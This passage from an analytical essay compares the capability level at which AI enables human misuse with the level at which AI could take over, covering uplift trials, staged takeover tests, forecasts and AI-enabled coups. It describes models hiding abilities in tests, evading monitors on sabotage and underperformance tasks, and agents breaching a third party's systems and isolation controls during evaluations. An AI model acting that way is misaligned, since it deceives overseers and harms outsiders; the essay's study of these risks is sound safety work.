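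Trials also take longer than the time between model releases. Participants in the Hong trial started with Claude Opus 4 and its contemporaries in June 2025. They got access to GPT-5 with about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. By the time the paper appeared the following February, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. The trial remains good evidence about the models of mid-2025, but a developer deciding whether to release a new model needs evidence about that model.

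Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting the uplift of new models from their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions:

> Predicted U = *β*<sub>1</sub> × score on benchmark 1 + *β*<sub>2</sub> × score on benchmark 2 + …

Researchers would estimate the weights, *β*, from past trials and run new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift was worryingly high. But there is little data to estimate the weights from. Vaccaro and colleagues list only nine public evaluations, spread over several tasks, and some give no figure for uplift. The equation also stops working once models reach the top of a benchmark, because their scores can no longer rise even if their abilities do.

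Anthropic was already running out of useful tests in 2025. In its report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic said that Opus 4 beat the average expert on a test of virology troubleshooting, but the previous model had too, so the test no longer helped. Opus 4 did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. Anthropic put little weight on this reassuring result because the human grading was unreliable. It also could not say what score should worry it on a third test, of unusual biological knowledge.

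Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* similarly concludes that the industry's tests measure very little of what matters. This is largely why they do not provide strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adopting its ASL-3 protections, because the tests showed that the danger was plausible.

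These problems contributed to Anthropic's decision to rewrite its policy in February 2026. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other developers and governments to act. But it wrote that its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected, and that biology had become a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it had supported did not settle the matter either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished. Anthropic's other reasons for the rewrite included slow government action and safeguards that it thought no company could achieve alone.

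Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes the same problem in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. More than nine months after Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 protections, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk they addressed was high. He concludes that it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk, yet late enough for their warnings to persuade the world.

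This ambiguity is a much smaller problem for a threshold that triggers safeguards than for one that sets a ceiling on development. Anthropic could adopt its safeguards as a precaution, at a reasonable cost, without knowing whether Opus 4 was over the threshold. Halting development costs far more, and a company that wants its rivals to halt too has to convince them that the danger is real. A test that can show only that a model might be dangerous is often enough to justify safeguards but rarely enough to justify a halt.

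### Testing for takeover in pieces

A full test of takeover ability would mean letting AI systems try to defeat humanity under conditions in which they might succeed, so it can't be done safely. A simulation would have to predict how governments, armies, companies and billions of people would respond, and nobody knows how to build one that does this reliably.

What testers can do is examine the abilities that a takeover would require. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, lets models attack simulated company networks. Developers can also test whether a model recognises that it is in a test, deceives a monitor or slips a flaw into code without a reviewer noticing. The three stages of takeover used earlier are not equally open to testing:

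| Stage | What testers can try | What they cannot reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Escape the developer's control | Let a model attack a copy of the developer's own systems | Weaknesses in the real systems that the copy lacks |
| Gather resources unnoticed | Give it small commercial or technical projects in a closed setting | Months of activity across the real economy |
| Overcome human resistance | Test separate skills, such as persuasion or attacks on practice targets | The response of a world that knows it is under attack |

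These tests can also measure countermeasures. When a model repeatedly tries to get past a developer's monitoring, the developer learns about both the model and the monitoring, which is useful because the takeover limit depends on both. But the result applies only while the monitoring stays the same.

Good results on separate abilities do not show how well a model would combine them. Anthropic's tests for automated AI research in 2025 had this problem. On one task, Opus 4 could make a piece of code run about 74 times faster, compared with 16 times for its predecessor, but it did worse than its predecessor on a second group of research tasks. No formula could use these scores to determine whether the model could replace a researcher, so Anthropic also asked its own staff. All the researchers surveyed agreed that Opus 4 could not do the work of an entry-level colleague by itself. Their opinion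 and the low scores on most of the tests settled the question for that model.

### When inability stops being a good argument

A developer can show that a system is below the takeover limit by measuring just one necessary stage of a takeover, if the system's chance of succeeding at that stage is low enough. T, the chance of a successful takeover, cannot be higher than the chance of succeeding at any one necessary stage. For example, if a system must escape to take over and has less than a 1% chance of escaping, T is below 1%, even if the system would be unstoppable once it escaped.

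Suppose a model fails to escape in 300 realistic attempts. If its chance of escaping on each attempt were 1% or more, it would fail all 300 times in at most about 5% of such experiments, so the testers can be fairly confident that its chance is below 1%. This argument is strong whether or not the model's aims are good, provided that the model really tried to escape.

The argument weakens as systems improve. If a later model escapes in 30 of the 300 attempts, its chance of passing this stage is about 10%. To keep T below 1%, the developer then has to show that the model would have less than a 10% chance of getting through the remaining stages. If later models escape regularly and can also gather resources, the argument depends entirely on human resistance, the stage that testers know least about. Escape can also stop being a necessary stage, since a model with broad access to its developer's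 systems might do serious damage without escaping.

A capable system might also perform below its ability on purpose. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model can escape, and that a model with this ability would succeed whenever it tried. The model then fails the test. How far this should reassure them depends on how likely a capable model would be to hide its ability:

| Chance that a capable model hides its ability | Chance, after a failed test, that the model can escape |
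|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10% |

A model may fail a test because it is hiding an ability. To do this, it must recognise the test, see a reason to fail and fail convincingly. Weak models are unlikely to manage all three, so their failures are good evidence that they lack the ability. Models near the takeover limit might manage it, so failures are least reliable as evidence where they matter most. Passing is more reliable evidence, since a model cannot pass a well-designed test of an ability it lacks.

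The current version of Anthropic's policy warns that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It also says the company cannot yet specify which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

Anthropic's experience with its old threshold for AI research shows how quickly an argument from inability can weaken. In May 2025 its researchers agreed unanimously that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that it was finding the threshold hard to rule out for Opus 4.6, even though that threshold was far below the takeover limit. As its models improved, Anthropic was running out of tests that could rule the threshold out, as had already happened in biology. The difficulty did not come from any evidence that the model was hiding its abilities.

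### Degree or kind

Tests of misuse uplift and tests of takeover capability both use safe tasks in place of dangerous ones, and neither can include an actual attack or takeover. Both can also underestimate a model if the people using it fail to draw out its full ability. The novices in the Zhang study often did worse than the AI would have done alone. Professional testers make similar mistakes. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had run some tests without basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

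For systems well below the takeover limit, the difference in how well the two limits can be measured is one of degree. It can even be easier for a developer to rule out takeover than misuse. To rule out takeover, the developer only needs to show that the system reliably fails at one necessary stage. That may not rule out misuse, because a human attacker may be able to complete that stage without the model's help, as when someone skilled with laboratory equipment gets other assistance from a model that cannot handle it.

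Near the takeover limit, measuring takeover capability becomes different in kind from measuring misuse uplift, partly because researchers can keep making misuse trials more realistic. They could recruit more skilled participants, give them a year and have them complete a whole project with a harmless organism. Each improvement would leave less to guesswork. No harmless version of overcoming human resistance could be made steadily more realistic in the same way.

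The other reason is that the system under test may have an interest in the result. A model could hold back in an uplift trial too, but the trial would still measure its usefulness to attackers correctly unless it later gave them help that it had withheld from the participants. In a takeover test, by contrast, a model that hides its ability until it has a real opportunity is the danger that the testers are looking for.

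Developers therefore have good reason to test for takeover abilities early, while failing a test is still evidence that a model lacks the ability, and to set triggers at the stages they can test. If they wait until a system might be able to take over, they will have to judge it partly on evidence the system could have influenced.

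## How far apart the two limits lie

Nobody has located either limit precisely, so nobody can calculate the exact distance between them. How wide the gap looks also depends a good deal on the unit. On the invented scale, the misuse limit was at 50 and the takeover limit at 90, but those 40 points could represent ten months of progress or ten years, and one missing ability or a dozen.

### Three measures of distance

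Calendar time is the most useful measure of the gap for anyone who has to prepare. It runs from the day a model first crosses the misuse limit to the day a model first crosses the takeover limit. It depends on the pace of AI progress, so it can shrink even if neither limit changes.

A general capability scale measures the gap between the two limits by how much AI has to improve, however long that takes. The best-known candidate is METR's time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. A model with a horizon of eight hours can complete, at that rate, tasks that take a person a working day.

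One can also list every ability a takeover would require and count those AI still lacks. The count depends on how finely one divides the list, but unlike a single scale, it reflects that one missing ability can be enough to stop a takeover.

The three measures can give very different results. A model might lack only one ability that a takeover requires, such as the ability to get physical work done. Its distance in task length might be close to zero, since tasks done at a computer don't test for physical work. In calendar time, it might be ten years away if it had to wait for better robots, or three months away if it could hire people who didn't know what they were working on.

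The number of missing abilities is also a poor guide to timing unless one knows whether they will arrive together. Suppose a takeover needs five more abilities, each with a 50% chance of arriving within two years. The chance of having all five by then is about 3% if they arrive independently, but 50% if a single general improvement would bring them all at once.

### Converting months into task length

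If task length keeps doubling at a steady rate, converting calendar time into capability is simple:

> Doublings = gap in months ÷ months per doubling
>
> Growth in task length = 2<sup>doublings</sup>

A gap of 30 months, for example, is roughly the time from May 2025, when Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections, to November 2027, about when some forecasters think AI could surpass top experts at nearly everything.

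| Task length doubles every | Doublings in 30 months | Growth in task length | A one-day task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4.3 | about 20-fold | a month of work |
| 4 months | 7.5 | about 180-fold | nine months of work |

Over the same 30 months, task length therefore grows nine times as much at the faster rate. If a takeover required a 180-fold increase in task length, AI would reach that level in 30 months at the faster rate but would need more than four years at the slower one.

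In early 2025, METR first estimated that AI models' time horizon was doubling every seven months. More recently, its plot showed a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, so four months is the better figure for now.

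The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. If horizons double every four months, that error would shift the date when AI reaches a given task length by about five months. Even a 10% change in the doubling time matters over a long gap. In 30 months, horizons would grow 113-fold if they doubled every 4.4 months, and more than 300-fold if they doubled every 3.6 months.

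A bigger problem is that nobody knows which task length corresponds to the takeover limit. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had the same problem with a much easier milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They said it was unclear what time horizon this would take, or whether any finite one would be enough, and began using other measures. The time horizon needed for takeover is likely to be at least as hard to estimate.

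### Why the gap may be wide

The main argument for a wide gap compares what each kind of attacker already has.

| What is needed | A person using AI | AI acting against humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Money and equipment | Often has some already | Has to earn, steal or be given them |
| Physical work | Has hands | Has to recruit or deceive people, or control robots |
| Somewhere to operate | A home, an office or a laboratory | Computers that people can switch off |
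| Specialist skill | Gets it from the model | Has to supply all of it |
| Scale of success | One release or one attack may be enough | Has to defeat everyone who resists, and then stay in power |

The table leaves out intent, since the takeover limit assumes that the AI system tries.

The last row probably matters most. A terrorist can succeed under the misuse definition even if he is in prison a week later, but an AI system that killed most people would still need electricity, replacement chips and somebody or something to maintain its hardware. Greenblatt has described a takeover in which escaped AI systems first build their own industrial base, run by robots or human loyalists, and only then release biological weapons. Without that base, the systems might take over and then break down because there was no one to repair them.

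But Greenblatt, like Karnofsky, thinks that systems of roughly human ability might be able to take over if they coordinated well. Large conspiracies are hard for people because anyone they recruit may betray them, a problem that copies of one AI might not have.

The historical record also seems to support a wide gap. Anthropic began treating a model as possibly over its biological threshold in May 2025. OpenAI's models were approaching its High threshold for biology in June 2025, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI released a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. Eighteen months after the first of these decisions, AI has not taken over the world, even though task length has grown about 23-fold if it doubled every four months.

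The absence of a takeover so far is weak evidence that current systems are below the takeover limit, because a system past the limit may never try. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that current systems were past the limit, and that such systems would have a 5% chance of trying and a 20% chance of succeeding if they did. Even if current systems were past the limit, the chance of seeing no takeover would be 99%, so its absence should lower the estimate only from 10% to about 9.9%.

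Current models' weaknesses are better evidence. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A takeover would involve many problems of this sort, with no quick way to check the answer and no second chance after a serious mistake. A model that needs a clear score to improve its work would be poorly prepared for them, but it could still be very dangerous if the person using it supplied the judgement.

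### Models that carry out whole attacks

The difference between helping an attacker and acting alone has shrunk fastest in cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On September 1 it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

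OpenAI based the rating on benchmarks and on experts' tests against real software. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test set from 20 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert tests, it built one attack that broke out of a hardened browser when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

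The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested whether such skills are enough for a complete attack. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder network, with stronger security and no entry point deliberately left by its designers.

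| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months on the network, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. AISI's chief executive said he had expected it to "hold for a lot longer". The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and made or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

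Twelve runs is a small sample, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all of them. If its true success rate on this network were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so. The result is harder to generalise to other networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real defender who noticed the intrusion in the tenth hour could have disconnected the machines.

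Astra did less well on another outside test. The security firm Irregular ran it on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's success rate on the Hard challenges was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved a single Elite challenge. So even in cybersecurity, its strongest field, Astra does not score near the top of every test.

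Better hacking can bring a system much closer to the takeover limit without pushing it over. In the earlier example, each of the three stages has a 10% chance of success, so the combined chance is 0.1%. If better hacking raised the chance of escaping the developer's control from 10% to 90% and left the other stages unchanged, the combined chance would rise to 0.9%, just below the 1% limit. Raising either of the other stages from 10% to 12% would then take the system over the limit.

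Some of OpenAI's other findings concern that first stage directly. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When told to underperform in evaluations, Astra could do so without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so this evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

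In a real incident, agents running a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym compromised the systems of a third party, the AI company Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but the incident showed that an AI system can cause a security breach without any human attacker wanting one. OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks afterwards and built tests in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging about how Astra tends to behave, but it doesn't move Astra any further from the takeover limit.

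### Research that speeds itself up

A wide gap in abilities is little comfort if AI can cross it quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some of the most detailed figures on how much research the company's agents can already do. The figures cover tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents, grouped by how long a person would have needed. The table uses the estimates reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

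| Time a person would need | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents were given tasks twice as long as in March and succeeded more often, so the task length they could handle in this real work was doubling in less than seven months. This assumes that researchers gave the agents similar kinds of tasks in both months. The researchers may have learned which tasks the agents do well, which would make progress look faster than it was.

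The agents' success also varied widely around the average, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development, although some of its researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

An agent can save researchers time on this work without making AI progress itself faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest anyone outside a developer has come to determining whether agents speed up progress. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively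 attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

The doubling is far from certain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from growing over the next year.

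A growing acceleration affects the gap in a surprising way. Suppose the takeover limit is either two or five years away at the old pace of progress.

| Pace of progress | Two years' distance takes | Five years' distance takes |
|---|---|---|
| The old pace | 24 months | 60 months |
| 1.4 times the old pace | 17 months | 43 months |
| Twice the old pace | 12 months | 30 months |
| Twice the old pace, and doubling again every six months | 7.5 months | 13 months |

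If AI progresses at a steady pace, estimating the distance between the two limits as two years' worth of progress when it is really five puts the predicted date of takeover capability off by three years. If the pace keeps doubling, the same error changes the date by less than six months. People who disagree strongly about how capable AI must be to take over may then have little reason to disagree about when it will get there.

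There is fairly good evidence that the two limits are far apart in abilities, because current models visibly lack abilities that a takeover would need. The time between reaching one limit and the other could still be short if research acceleration compounds, but a single assessment at one company is not enough to establish whether it does.

### The forecasts and what could slow them

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think it will probably compound. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They calculate from METR's findings that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026 was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

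They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. They reached this date by several methods:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration today | February 2027 |
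| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much AI speeds up software research as models improve | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

Most of the five methods rely on information from the same company or on METR's estimate for it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent methods would be. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If Karnofsky is right that AI of about human ability could take over by force of numbers, systems that outperform top experts would probably be past the takeover limit, unless countermeasures had improved greatly by then.

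Four days before Anthropic announced that it had crossed its threshold for automated research, Cotra (2026) argued from METR's report, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that it had already done so. She noted that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration would put superintelligence within a year.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts call for caution because they have erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They had expected faster progress, but within months they were surprised by how fast one company was moving. Their dates have also moved by a year or more at a time. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* had already brought Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding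 forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the forecasts rest on the wrong data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the task lengths implied by benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google report from internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based task length is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Each gap is a little over five doublings, or about 20 months of progress at four months per doubling.

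A constant ratio would shift both limits by the same amount, so it would not change the number of doublings between them. Naam's more damaging finding is that OpenAI's internal task length grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If so, each doubling takes longer in real work than on METR's tasks, and the calendar gap is wider. This is compatible with the success rates in OpenAI's report, which show a doubling in less than seven months but don't show that it took only four.

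In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader case for a slower pace. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a large and growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's new tests fit that view, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' poor results on open-ended work did not surprise him.

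Their argument also bears on the takeover limit, though they may not have intended it to. If hospitals, banks and armies are slow to hand work to AI, then AI systems have less access to money, infrastructure and weapons, and a takeover is harder at any level of ability. But slow adoption protects people only if an AI system would need those institutions to take over. AI companies have already reorganised their own research around AI, and a system there could influence its successors or get hold of large amounts of computing power. Their disagreement with the AI Futures Project may depend largely on whether developments inside a few companies can move faster than everything outside them.

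### Whether a sweet spot exists

The gap's usefulness would depend on what AI could do for people while it lasted. Carlsmith hopes that AI will be able to help greatly with safety before it can disempower humanity. One critic argues that any AI able to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, would also be able to defeat humanity.

The argument begins with Greenblatt's example of AI systems that surpass top human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other digital research. The critic thinks these abilities, combined with the systems' speed and number, could be enough to take over the world. Less capable systems might be safe, but the critic doubts they could make real progress on alignment.

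Developers also could not count on such a system failing to notice that its aims differed from theirs. Any set of human instructions contains conflicts, and a system that stopped to ask about each one would never finish anything, so it has to be good at weighing competing aims. In doing alignment research, it would spend the equivalent of years thinking about what AI systems really want. The critic expects it to apply that skill to itself, and then to wonder why it should help.

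The critic thinks that even if there were a level of ability at which AI could solve alignment but not rebel, developers would miss it, because their tools are too crude to stop within such a narrow range and competition would push them past it.

Greenblatt replied that he had never relied on AI systems being unaware of their own aims. He said developers might get useful work from systems that know they are misaligned by restricting and checking what those systems do. He also questioned why the critic assumed misaligned aims. He thinks that systems this capable are reasonably likely not to scheme against people even by default, and that more effort could raise that chance substantially. The critic answered that the problem itself assumes misalignment, because if developers could already make a powerful system with the right aims, they would not need it to solve alignment for them.

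Part of the dispute is about how much of the safety work AI has to do. Greenblatt conceded that AI systems trusted to do *all* of it would be able to take over, almost by definition. He and the critic largely agree about full automation. But he thinks people could get a lot of help, short of full automation, from systems they still control. On the invented scale, with a takeover limit of 90, partial help might become valuable at 60 and full automation possible only at 92. Partial help would then have a useful range 30 points wide, while full automation would have none.

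Greenblatt and the critic disagree about whether partial help is enough. Greenblatt wants people to use weaker AI to help align systems only slightly more capable than top human experts, and then let those systems take over the research. His plan requires an AI that does what its developers intend on hard-to-check work and doesn't plot against them, but it doesn't require one with perfect human values. The critic thinks that controlling what even a weak AI wants is the fundamental unsolved problem, and that partial progress on it brings almost no safety. Another participant compared alignment to digging in sand that may have bedrock underneath. If there are only countless small problems, more labour will solve them, but if some require a breakthrough of genius, labour at an ordinary human level may never solve those.

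The record of 2026 supports Greenblatt's view that there is a range of capability in which AI gives real research help without being able to take over. AI systems already do a substantial share of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and there is no good evidence that they could defeat humanity, so such a range evidently exists. It is much less clear whether it includes enough safety research. Designing evaluations is part of safety research, and METR's staff found nothing useful in the models' designs. Agents do best at monitoring training runs, which mainly helps produce the next model. If AI automates the checkable parts of research first, it may mostly speed up the approach to the takeover limit before it can do much to make that approach safer.

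### Whether the order could reverse

So far the misuse limit has been the lower one. If the limits depended only on raw ability, this order would be hard to reverse. A system that could defeat all of humanity could presumably help a terrorist harm a small part of it, since most routes to takeover include hacking, weapons or manipulating large numbers of people. A narrow system might be an exception. For example, a developer could remove biology from a model's training data but leave the model excellent at AI research and at deceiving monitors. That model would still be very useful to someone planning a cyberattack or a coup.

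The order can reverse once safeguards and access count as well as ability. A developer that gets better at blocking harmful requests raises the level at which misuse becomes dangerous. If it also gives its AI more freedom inside the company, it lowers the level at which a takeover becomes possible. The numbers here are again invented:

| Situation | Misuse becomes dangerous at | Takeover becomes possible at |
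|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, and close human supervision | 50 | 90 |
| Strong safeguards, and close human supervision | 80 | 90 |
| Strong safeguards, and wide access inside the company | 80 | 75 |

In the last row, a model at 77 is safe to offer to the public but unsafe to use in the developer's own research. This case is plausible because developers have commercial reasons to release a model and use it in their research at the same time. An unreleased model can produce the same reversal more simply. Unless it is stolen, nobody outside the company can misuse it, so most of the remaining danger comes from the company's own staff and from the model itself.

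A reversal is much less likely where a developer publishes its model's weights, because the misuse limit then returns to 50.

### What would narrow the estimates

The date when the gap began is uncertain. If Claude Opus 4 was over the misuse limit in May 2025, the 30-month gap ends in November 2027. But Anthropic never established that it was. If the first model over the limit was GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the gap to November 2027 is only 14 months, or about an 11-fold increase in task length at four months per doubling. Uplift trials that test late-2026 models on a whole laboratory project would help to decide between these two starting dates.

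Network tests with active defenders would show more about takeover capability than further wins on undefended networks. AISI could run the same model on the same network with and without a security team. If the team cut the success rate from 100% to 10%, human resistance would be a major obstacle, and the distance to takeover would be greater than the December results suggest. If the rate barely fell, one of the better arguments for a wide gap between the two limits would be weaker.

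Repeating METR's assessment at Anthropic and extending it to other companies would test whether acceleration compounds. An acceleration that stayed near 1.7 for a year would support the steady rows of the table above, and one that reached 3 or 4 would support the last row. If no company has a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, and there has been no deliberate slowdown, the forecasts from all five of the AI Futures Project's methods will have been too early.

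Progress on open-ended work deserves at least as much attention as speed. If METR's staff began to find AI-designed evaluations useful, or if the task lengths that OpenAI and Google see in their own work began to catch up with the benchmarks, that would be an important sign that AI was gaining the judgement a takeover requires along with the technical skill. If the gap that Kapoor and his co-authors describe kept growing, AI could become extremely good at helping attackers while remaining a poor strategist on its own behalf.

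One participant in the alignment debate proposed a more direct test: train a model for a single dangerous ability, such as persuasion, and see how good it gets. If a model trained specifically to persuade is still unimpressive, another model with the same design and computing power is unlikely to have become dangerously persuasive by accident. The test could help developers measure how many abilities are missing instead of guessing. But it requires them to deliberately train the ability they fear, and a model that hid its ability would make the result unreliable, so they would have to start with abilities that are still well short of dangerous.

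## Where the two overlap and what goes wrong when they are confused

A terrorist using a chatbot is easy to tell apart from an AI system with its own aims. A president or company chief who used AI to seize power would be harder to classify. That would be misuse, because a person would be using AI to cause harm on purpose, but it could also be a takeover that leaves people, rather than an AI, in charge.

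### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country. It concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Forethought thinks the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

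More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely see one. Plotters need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and in a democracy most of these people stay loyal to its institutions. Advanced AI could remove that obstacle in three ways:

- AI systems replace soldiers or officials and openly obey a single leader.
- AI systems appear to serve an institution but are secretly loyal to someone else, such as the head of the company that built them.
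- A few people have exclusive access to AI that is much more capable than anyone else's.

AI that is openly or secretly loyal to particular people is most dangerous after governments and armies have handed much of their work to AI. Even without that handover, exclusive access to advanced AI could be enough to seize power. One group could gain exclusive access if only one or two projects can afford to compete, if one project pulls far ahead by automating its research, or if a government merges them. Inside the leading project, managers might restrict the most dangerous abilities to a handful of people while the chief executive demands unrestricted use, and few employees would be left to notice if AI had replaced most of the researchers.

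The group could then use AI to hack the army's autonomous weapons, secretly design and build its own weapons, or plan a more traditional coup. It might not have to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Forethought argues that a coup in the country leading AI development could eventually give the coup's leaders control of the rest of the world. AI could also keep them in power indefinitely.

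People plotting a coup already have much of what an AI acting alone would lack. In the earlier example, an AI under strict monitoring had a 10% chance of success at each of three stages, and so a 0.1% chance of taking over. If a head of state uses the same AI to stage a coup, the AI doesn't need to escape or gather resources in secret. The only remaining stage is overcoming human resistance, and if the chance of success there is still 10%, the coup is 100 times as likely to succeed as a takeover by the AI alone. AI could therefore make a coup possible while still well below the takeover limit, although Forethought thinks this would require AI far more capable than that of early 2025.

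Better alignment could even help people plotting a coup, who need an AI that reliably does what they want. If the AI is secretly misaligned, the coup might succeed and the AI might later take power from the people it helped.

Developers' thresholds are poorly suited to this danger. Misuse thresholds mostly concern how much a model helps novices or expert teams outside the company, and sabotage thresholds concern what a model might do on its own. Neither covers a chief executive who orders the removal of a model's safeguards. Anthropic's recommended industry standard for automated research is an exception, because it includes controls on insiders up to the chief executive.

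### Skills that serve either kind of attacker

A model that can break into a hospital's computers for a criminal can also break into them for its own purposes. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that hacking skills that help defenders can also help malicious people steal credentials and speed up attacks, and that OpenAI's own models have used such skills to get past controls meant to isolate them.

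The victim may not be able to tell which kind of attacker is responsible. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, described a break-in "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" in its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and that it had been testing them. Hugging Face had to contain the intruders regardless of which kind of attacker was responsible.

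Hacking could help an AI at every stage of a takeover, from escaping its developer to stealing money or computing power to disabling the systems people would use to resist. Biological skills would help mainly at the last stage, when an AI might release a pathogen or threaten to. They are more immediately useful to a terrorist, because an AI seeking lasting power would still need people to keep the data centres running. Crossing a biological threshold is therefore weaker evidence that an AI could take over than crossing a cybersecurity threshold.

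### Dangerous in one way but not the other

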